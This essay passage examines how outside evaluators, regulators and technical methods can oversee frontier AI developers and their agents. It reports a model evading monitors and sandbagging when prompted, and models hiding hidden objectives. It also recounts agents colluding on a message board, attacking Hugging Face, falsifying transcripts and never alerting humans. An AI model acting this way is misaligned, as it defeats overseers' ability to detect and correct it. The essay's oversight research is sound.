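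| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as in the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have desks and computers at Anthropic and about the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, it can require redactions only in narrow categories it set in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted passage. The six work apart from METR's other staff, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

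These limits on redaction are much tighter than the ones METR accepted for its November report, which came out three weeks later. McCandlish has said that the two projects are separate, so the heavy redactions in November neither broke the October promise nor tested it. The first test will come when the embedded team wants to publish something Anthropic considers a secret.

Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits. The exclusion of architecture is the most troublesome. METR's 2025 checklist included the question of whether the model did much of its computation where no reader of its chain of thought could see it, and the answer depends on the architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when enough is at stake. The company therefore decides what is relevant,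 as the case agent does under the FBI's procedures.

In the first tier, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes, and will consider giving it more access and freedom afterward. Some probation is sensible for an organization that has never handled a company's secrets. But a new evaluator may well suspect that a harsh first report would keep it from being promoted, even if Anthropic doesn't intend that. Anthropic could remove most of that suspicion by setting the conditions for promotion in advance and basing them on how well the evaluator protects secrets.

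### Who gets in

Anthropic also named Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as an embedded evaluator, and said in October that it was talking to Hugging Face and others. OpenAI announced its four outside assessors later, on November 16. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot.

In each case, the company chose its evaluators. Anthropic says it looks for evaluators who own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. This excludes the most obvious conflicts of interest, but Gujarat's plants could also have found auditors who owned no part of them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

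A government evaluator that works by invitation has little more power than other outside evaluators, because the company is free to refuse. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had worked with the institute before. According to the *Financial Times*, the decision caused concern inside the institute and elsewhere in the British government.

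Companies also control how quickly evidence arrives. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI, planned for two days, took six days over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the records of what the agents had done, and they received a more complete set only on the last visit. They praised the access they eventually got. If they had kept to the original schedule, they would have had to write their report from the incomplete records.

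### Levels of assurance

A company can advertise an outside review as independent evaluation whether the evaluator gets a week with a finished model or a permanent office in the building. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. At higher levels, auditors have deeper access and rely less on the company's word.

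At AAL-1, an auditor spends a limited time on particular systems and relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues consider this a baseline for advanced AI developers. AAL-2 requires deeper access and covers the company's practices as well as the model. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-3 requires still stronger verification. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and would work even if the company were actively trying to deceive the auditor, so countries might be able to rely on it in a treaty.

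METR's review of 2025 belongs at about the first level. Its November 2026 assessment probably reached the second in depth of access, but only on one question. The embedded team is permanent enough for a higher level, but it still reads Anthropic's records on Anthropic's computers, and Anthropic decides which categories the team cannot see. No arrangement so far comes close to AAL-4, which would need evidence the company does not control, such as independent measurements of how much computing power it uses and for what.

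Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues that companies should publish their evidence before anyone talks about auditing. There is a strong case for that order, because financial auditors compare accounts with detailed rules that took decades to settle, so passing an audit has a fairly definite meaning. Nobody has written comparable rules for deciding whether an AI model is safe enough, and experts who see the same data still disagree. An auditor's certificate would therefore make one group's opinion look like a measurement. If the evidence were public, many researchers could debate it, and useful standards might result.

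Some evidence is dangerous to publish. Test results on biological weapons could help someone build one, and McCandlish's worry about a roadmap applies to much of what METR read in November. Audits are the obvious way to check such evidence without publishing it. As little evidence as possible should be kept from the public, but companies currently decide how much to withhold.

Anthropic's safety policy sets written thresholds, which partly substitute for outside standards. After reading METR's November report, Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of whether it had crossed the threshold. An evaluator with the unredacted evidence could also answer that question, and readers could compare the two answers.

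### What governments require

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, and a company can end them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026, did little to change that. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The one-page accord lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but doesn't specify how evaluations should work, so one that the company must approve before publication would arguably satisfy it.

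In the United States, Illinois SB 315 is meant to make outside audits of large AI developers a legal duty, and California has a law on the auditors themselves. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. Disclosure makes it embarrassing to have used none, but it reveals much less about whether the evaluators saw enough to notice a problem.

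The European Union has the strongest formal power. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can conduct its own evaluation of a general-purpose AI model if the information it has requested is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the Union. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses.

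This power changes who chooses the evaluator, which none of the voluntary arrangements do. It would also let officials check a company's answers against the model instead of relying on the answers alone. But the power covers access to a model more clearly than it covers private interviews with staff or the internal records METR used in November. The Commission also needs enough experts who know what to ask for, and the companies are competing to hire the same people.

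Only requiring each company to hire an auditor could easily make matters worse. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and they were unreliable until the researchers stopped the plants from choosing and paying their own auditors. An AI law could make both changes at little cost by having a public body assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them from a fee on developers. The public body could also send a second evaluator, without warning, to repeat a random share of the work.

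## AI agents as the source of evidence about themselves

METR's embedded team has about the same access as Anthropic's own staff, but the staff often learn about an AI agent's work from the agent itself.

A reviewer of an AI delegate has five main kinds of evidence, and the agent influences all of them to some degree:

| Evidence | How far the agent shapes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Its reports | It chooses the facts and the wording | It may leave out a failure, or not know about one |
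| Its chain of thought | It writes all of it, though usually not for a reader | The text may omit what really drove the answer |
| Logs of its actions | Other software writes them, but the agent chooses the actions and may be able to reach the log | Entries can be missing or false |
| Its behavior in tests | The reviewer sets up the situation, and the agent decides what to do | It may act differently when it recognizes a test |
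| Its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text | They are a by-product of its work | Few people can interpret them |

Reviewers of AI have one advantage over courts and regulators, because a developer can train an AI agent to report on itself more honestly and then measure whether it does.

### Training a model to confess

A legal duty of candor relies on penalties for people who break it, but OpenAI has tried something closer to an amnesty. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a *confession* after its main answer.

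In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, including implicit ones, and assesses whether the answer followed each. It also notes any uncertainties and close calls. A separate model grades the confession only for honesty, and this grade never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats therefore earns more reward in training if it admits cheating than if it denies it.

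In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but did not get the counts right. These labels might have fooled a careless grader, but the model reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

The model has to address every instruction on the list, which makes omissions harder, much as METR's assurance checklist did for Anthropic. But the model also draws up the list, so it could leave an instruction off.

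In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model misbehaved. If it broke instructions in 44% of cases, it failed to confess one violation in ten, but if the rate was 8.8%, it failed to confess half.

OpenAI also deliberately trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model's main answers got worse while appearing to improve, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI explains this by arguing that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a coherent story that will satisfy the grader. This is plausible for current models but may not hold for a model that can easily invent such stories.

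Almost all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its own mistake. The surveillance court's Rule 13 has the same gap, since it requires the government to correct an error only after discovering it. It is reassuring that concealment was rare, but a reviewer who relies on confessions will still miss these errors. A simple word counter would have caught the mistake in the letter whether or not the model detected it.

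The amnesty also covers only the reward in training. When a deployed agent confesses, people may correct it, restrict it or shut it off. That would matter to an agent with an aim of its own to protect. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and its small experiment does not establish how such an agent would behave.

### Reading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought can be more revealing than its reports on its own conduct, because the model writes it to work out an answer rather than to describe what it did. Models also solve many problems better when they reason in writing, so the chain of thought often contains steps they needed to reach the answer.

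Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if the reasoning it states matches the process that produced the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by inserting mistakes into models' reasoning and checking whether the answers changed. If an answer stays the same, the reasoning probably did little to produce it. The answers depended heavily on the stated reasoning in some tasks and very little in others, and larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks.

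In another test, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped clues to the answers into questions they gave AI models (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). When a clue changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and make up a different argument each time. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a study in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without that training.

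These results may make chains of thought look less useful for oversight than they are. A model can follow a hint without writing down any reasoning, but it may need to write some down to carry out a long, complicated deception. A monitor could then catch the serious cases despite missing many trivial ones.

That defense weakens as models learn to do more without writing it down, or to control what they write. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with the release of GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that the new model is less *monitorable* than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the safety document quoted in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, this means its chain of thought contains less evidence of its misbehavior. Astra also has more control over what its chain of thought contains. Forkast reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

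When researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing. It also sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text.

OpenAI stresses that these findings came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. This is good news if the flags depended only on what the model did, but if they also depended on its chain of thought, some of the drop could reflect less revealing reasoning. The FBI's filtering tool similarly improved the bureau's compliance figures by keeping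 some searches out of the count.

Astra's design may have contributed to the decline, because it uses a *looped transformer*, which can repeat internal computation without producing any text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. According to Gizmodo, Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that called monitoring chains of thought valuable but "fragile".

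Training pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its chain of thought. Developers can help keep the chain of thought monitorable by hiding it from the graders that decide the model's reward. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report on the Hugging Face break-in. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning and alert people, but the developer has to resist training the alarming passages away.

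### When a model recognizes the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect a laboratory test, but AI models can often recognize tests without being designed to. This recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, may change how a model behaves. A model might behave well because it expects someone to be watching, or badly because it assumes that nothing in the test is real.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published experiments on whether AI models behave differently when they reason about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) summarizes one finding, that adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models took covert actions. Awareness of being tested can therefore affect conduct. A later study of models with publicly available weights found at most small effects on their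 answers, so the effect probably varies between models and tasks.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the newest broad measurement of how well AI models can tell tests from real use. Twelve models were shown records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test session as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would earn 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

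These scores show that models can recognize tests when asked, but not that they consider whether they are being tested while working. The scores also depend partly on which model produced the real sessions. All the judges, whichever company made them, found one Claude model's sessions the most lifelike. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this.

Counting how often a model spontaneously mentions being tested avoids prompting it, but the count can be badly misleading. The UK AI Security Institute tested two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, both ways:

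| Measure | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterward | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Donnelly and colleagues report both rows. The first suggests that evaluation awareness more than tripled, while a reviewer who looked only at the second would conclude that it had fallen by almost four-fifths. Neither is exactly what a reviewer needs, because asking the question may itself prompt a model to notice the test.

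Test results are also hard to interpret when a model often says it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one advanced model because the model mentioned being tested so often. That was probably the right decision, because a clean result would have been weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, but publishing it might still have reassured people.

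The researchers who exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating measured its cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The equivalent for an AI agent is to review a random sample of its real work. This avoids unrealistic tests, but it can't safely show how the agent would behave in a rare emergency, and someone still has to judge whether the work was honest.

### Looking inside the model

Reading a model's activations is the closest AI counterpart to on-site observation, because the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the model's description of its own reasoning. But researchers can have every number inside a model without knowing what the numbers represent, just as the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse saw rust without understanding what it meant.

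Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested the value of different kinds of access to a model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that grade AI answers and to conceal this aim. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model, and three found the aim. Those three could examine the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies.

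This is encouraging evidence for deeper access, but it does not show that the successful teams succeeded because they could read activations, since they could also search the training data. Only one team had restricted access, and it may have failed because it was less skilled or less lucky.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger, repeatable version of the game. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI investigator, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, succeeding if any guess was right.

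The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. Its best tool, which used another AI model to generate many varied prompts, raised the rate to 58%. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped with some of the easier models, but never as much as the best prompting tools. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the internal tools made the investigator slightly worse on average.

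One reason was that the investigator often didn't know what to do with the evidence. In a model that cheated on programming problems, a tool for reading activations picked up signs of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for the cheating. Other tools produced false leads. When researchers altered a model's activations to make it more honest, it often admitted to faults it did not have, and the investigator wasted time pursuing them.

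A more capable investigator might use these tools better. The implanted behaviors may also have been unusually easy to find, because Sheshadri and colleagues added each one through narrow training, and bad tendencies that develop gradually could leave less obvious traces. The same paper cites a separate game in which conversation alone was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming, so good prompting can't replace internal access in every case.

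Donnelly and colleagues tested whether activations can reveal evaluation awareness that a model keeps out of its chain of thought. They trained a model not to mention tests in its reasoning, but to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, so that they would know when it had recognized a test. They then tried three families of methods for reading the activations, none of which used the meaning of the symbol.

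None of the methods could reliably predict when the model would produce the symbol. The model was an artificial case, and it responded mainly to obvious exam questions. It produced the symbol 99.7% of the time on one set of multiple-choice questions, but only 5% of the time on a well-known set of harmful requests. The failure is still discouraging, because obvious cues should have made prediction easier. Earlier studies had found signs of evaluation awareness in activations, but a method that works on average can still be unreliable for judging whether a model recognized a particular test.

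### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The best-documented attempt to reconstruct misconduct by AI agents from their own records is METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which required them to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve hidden data. The designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another.

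The investigators worked mainly from a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

METR used these records to reconstruct the events in fair detail. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most seemed more interested in how the test's automated scorer worked than in the answers themselves. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so.

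Without the chains of thought, the actions would have shown a break-in, but probably not that agents knew it was out of bounds, or that some gave up their own chance of passing to help the group.

The action logs were less trustworthy than they looked because the agents put considerable effort into falsifying their transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts to check for cheating. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of commands. The cases METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

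The agents didn't seem interested in disguising their chains of thought, even though these would have given them away to any scorer that read them. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's practice of not training on chains of thought may have made the agents unconcerned about who read them. If so, the practice preserved the most useful evidence in the investigation.

The investigators had two sets of records, so they could test for gaps. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages, although many transcripts were missing some activity. Hugging Face's own account of when it cut off the attackers also matched the transcripts. The message board was less reliable evidence because agents had gained administrator access to the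 system that held it before OpenAI copied the board. They could have changed some entries, though METR thought this unlikely.

No human could have read all the transcripts in six days, since many contained millions of words or word fragments. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The analyst agents made mistakes that took time to notice, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One described a disguised attempt to insert malicious code into a Hugging Face project without making clear that it was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the attempt.

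The people judging the agents relied on summaries written by copies of one of the models involved. METR didn't catch any of these analysts lying, but it wasn't confident that it would have. Using another developer's model for part of the analysis would have made matching errors less likely, though OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records. Checking more passages by hand would also have helped, but the investigators found even short extracts hard to understand without context.

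The investigators also couldn't question the unreleased model behind the other roughly 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They couldn't test how it would have behaved in a slightly different situation. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search them. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so readers have to rely on METR's paraphrases for the rest. METR stated that, apart from redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

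The agreed scope excluded some of the most important questions. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's own systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The investigators examined neither episode in detail. They also did not study how training had produced the behavior, whether the agents would have done something worse, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR had proposed covering these questions in a full investigation, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months.

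## Whether the human precedents hold for an agent more capable than its reviewers

METR and Redwood's investigators had most of the agents' records and still found short extracts hard to understand. Better access solves the problem of missing evidence, but it may not help an overseer who has the evidence and can't judge it. Duties of candor, advocates, letters to banks and resident inspectors mostly supply missing evidence, and they depend on someone on the overseer's side being able to understand it.

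### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines sat higher and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. The software read only one of the plane's two sensors at a time. After the crashes, Boeing changed it to use both.

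The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners but can delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who then act on the agency's behalf. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

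Boeing first designed its MCAS software to work only at high speeds and to move the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail, by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. About three hours after two senior managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who had not heard about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether the pilot had heard about the redesign.

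Boeing told the committee that it never hid MCAS. Its employees had described the system to the FAA by name and as new, had told the agency several times that it now worked at low speeds, and had let FAA staff observe the expanded version in flight tests. The committee accepted that the FAA had received information about MCAS, but it found notes of a 2013 meeting where Boeing employees worried about "greater certification and training impact" if they emphasized that the function was new. They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older system called speed trim, a framing that was technically accurate but selective.

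Boeing also withheld a test result that no rule required it to share. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But a less political inquiry agreed about how little the FAA understood. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and could not independently assess Boeing's work on it. Boeing had not updated some certification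 documents after the redesign, and the documents were so fragmented that none presented MCAS as a complete system. Some FAA engineers overseeing Boeing also had limited experience with key technical aspects of the plane.

The panel did not blame delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. It thought that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded an "issue paper", a formal analysis of an unusual design question, which would probably have exposed the danger. The MAX's certification produced 88 issue papers, none specifically about MCAS. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had not completely understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*.

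So the FAA had much of the information it needed but did not put it together. Once someone did, the danger was not hard to understand. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer authorized to act for the FAA asked colleagues in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. An FAA specialist who had seen the whole design could have asked the same question. Oversight of the MAX therefore failed because information was scattered and there were too few experts, and the case gives no reason to think that the system was beyond human understanding.

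### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with a separate provision for each problem. The first requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that changes a plane's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail, and to report later changes that would materially alter what they submitted. The FAA's draft notice *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* asks them to report a design change once it is more likely than not to go ahead. The FAA must also check at several points whether changes have made a system novel. These rules would have covered both MCAS and its redesign. The FAA has since proposed writing the disclosure duty into its regulations.

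The second provision concerns judgment. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* bars the FAA from delegating findings or safety reviews for a critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behavior behind them. For the MAX, the FAA would have had to check whether pilots really would respond within four seconds.

This provision has an exception for anything the FAA considers a "routine task", and Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to speed trim made it sound routine. The provision also depends on the FAA hiring people who can do the validating well. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found very few experts on human behavior among the agency's certification staff.

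### A reporter that learns what people would believe

The FAA could have hired more specialists, but there may be nobody who understands everything a highly capable AI system does. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault.

The vault's machinery is too complicated for the owners to follow, so they watch the diamond through a camera. The system can predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. To predict well, it probably has to represent where the diamond is. Suppose one sequence ends with a thief taking the diamond and leaving a photograph of it in front of the camera. The owners would still see a diamond, but the system's internal state would indicate that the real one was gone.

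The owners could train a *reporter*, a second AI component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases where they know the answer. But two different kinds of reporter could answer all of those cases correctly. One translates the internal state into an honest answer, while the other predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the camera footage misleads people, and in those cases people can't supply the right answer to train on.

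Adding harder cases to the training can make matters worse. Suppose the owners label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong because of misleading camera footage. The honest reporter will match only 980 of the labels, while the one that imitates human beliefs will match all 1,000, so training would favor the imitator.

Christiano and colleagues considered many ways around this. For example, developers could give the people who label cases AI assistance, or penalize reporters for using too much computation, in the hope that imitating a person takes more computation than translating. For each proposal, they found a conceivable situation in which it would fail.

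This was a deliberately severe standard, so the paper does not show that ordinary training produces imitators. Some later evidence is encouraging. Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations could often recover the correct answer, even for questions harder than those the classifiers were trained on. But the researchers could measure whether the method worked only because they knew the answers to all of these questions, which they would not if the system knew more than anyone checking it.

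### Weaker judges and stronger debaters

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed another approach, having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. They hoped that a judge who could never find the answer alone could still tell which side had exposed a flaw in the other's argument.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

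These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the debaters were much weaker than current models. The design also tested only one of the two problems, since the judges lacked the story but could easily have answered the questions if they had read it. Software told them which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the text, so they had some outside confirmation. The experiment is good evidence that opposing advocates help a judge who lacks information.

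*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) included tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less capable. Debate still did better than listening to a single AI adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

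Debate is also weak when arguments are long, because a dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many steps that the honest one can't find the error, even when sure there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. One AI system divides the claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The paper proves that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the argument isn't too sensitive to small changes in those estimates. It isn't yet known whether real arguments about software or research meet that condition.

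Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, they had AI models of different strengths play games in which one tries to deceive and the other tries to catch it. They measured the gap on the Elo scale that chess players use, where a player 400 points ahead should score about 91% against the weaker one. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of that size, even with intermediate AI overseers to bridge it:

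| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further as the gap widens. They come from artificial games and a fitted model, so the exact percentages mean little for a real company. The differences between the games are more useful because they suggest the choice of task can matter a great deal. Reviewers who can choose what to request should request things that are easier to check.

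A judge may also be persuaded by an argument she can't evaluate. A June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues), found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is very different from approving a technical plan, and experts may be harder to sway on their own subject. Still, a reviewer who hears only an AI delegate's case for its own work is like a judge in an ex parte hearing with an exceptionally good lawyer. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, persuasiveness helped the judges because each debater had an equally persuasive opponent.

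### Six conditions behind the human successes

The case against relying on human precedents can be put as an argument with six premises. Overseers have managed to supervise better-informed people because:

1. they could judge the evidence once they had it;
2. some insiders were willing to talk;
3. events left traces that the overseen party did not control;
4. the overseen party cared about sanctions;
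5. it could not closely predict what the reviewer would do; and
6. there was enough time to find a problem and act.

If none of these holds for a highly capable AI delegate, then the human record gives us little reason to expect success.

The argument is weaker than it looks because few of the human successes needed all six conditions. The banks that exposed Wirecard's missing money relied mainly on the third condition and didn't need anyone inside the company to confess. Another weakness is the assumption that each condition is simply present or absent, when most depend on how people set up the delegate's work.

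Whether the first condition holds depends on the task. A person can check whether a payment arrived, and a computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, however clever the system that wrote it. A thousand-page research plan is much harder to check. If most of a delegate's work is like the research plan, giving reviewers more documents won't help much.

Whistleblowing looks much less dependable when the insiders are AI agents. If 1,200 people had known about the break-in at Hugging Face, and each had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it would be about 0.2%. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and METR found no case of an agent alerting a human. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so adding copies adds few potential whistleblowers. Training might change this, since every copy of a model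 that reliably reports misconduct would report it. Human employees can still speak up, but they may not know what the agents have done.

The third condition, outside traces, often still holds. A delegate that sends money leaves a record at a bank, and one that attacks another company's computers may leave a record on them. Hugging Face's account of the attack helped confirm the transcripts. Work that stays inside the developer's own systems is harder to check, especially if an agent can gain control of the machine that stores the logs. Developers can avoid much of this problem by copying every log to a machine the agent can't reach.

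It is hard to know whether sanctions matter to an AI delegate. A delegate with no lasting aims may be indifferent to being shut off, so threats may not deter it, but it also has less reason to deceive anyone. If a shutdown would frustrate its aims, the threat could deter it but would also give it a reason to hide mistakes. Developers can retrain the delegate to change its behavior directly, which no court can do to a company, but they risk teaching it to conceal the behavior better. Fines and lawsuits still work on the company that deploys it.

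A capable delegate may predict its reviewer very well, particularly if the reviewer is another copy of the same model. But if a machine it can't access randomly picks 10% of its work for review after the work is finished, the delegate can't tell which pieces to be careful with, even if it knows the rate. Random selection doesn't help if the delegate can also predict which faults the reviewer will overlook, because it can then put those faults in all of its work.

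The sixth condition may be the hardest to preserve. The corrosion at Davis-Besse lasted at least four years, and the Senate's study of CIA interrogations took more than three. AI agents can do great damage in a few days. But overseers don't always use the time they have. After the first MAX crash, an FAA draft review noted gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but found no "noncompliances", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The plane kept flying until the second crash. With an AI delegate, the better protection is to require approval before any action that people can't reverse, however much that slows the delegate.

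### What reviewers can do only with an AI system

Reviewers also have some powers over AI systems that no court or regulator has over people. They can copy a delegate, put it back in the same situation and see what it does, as many times as they like.

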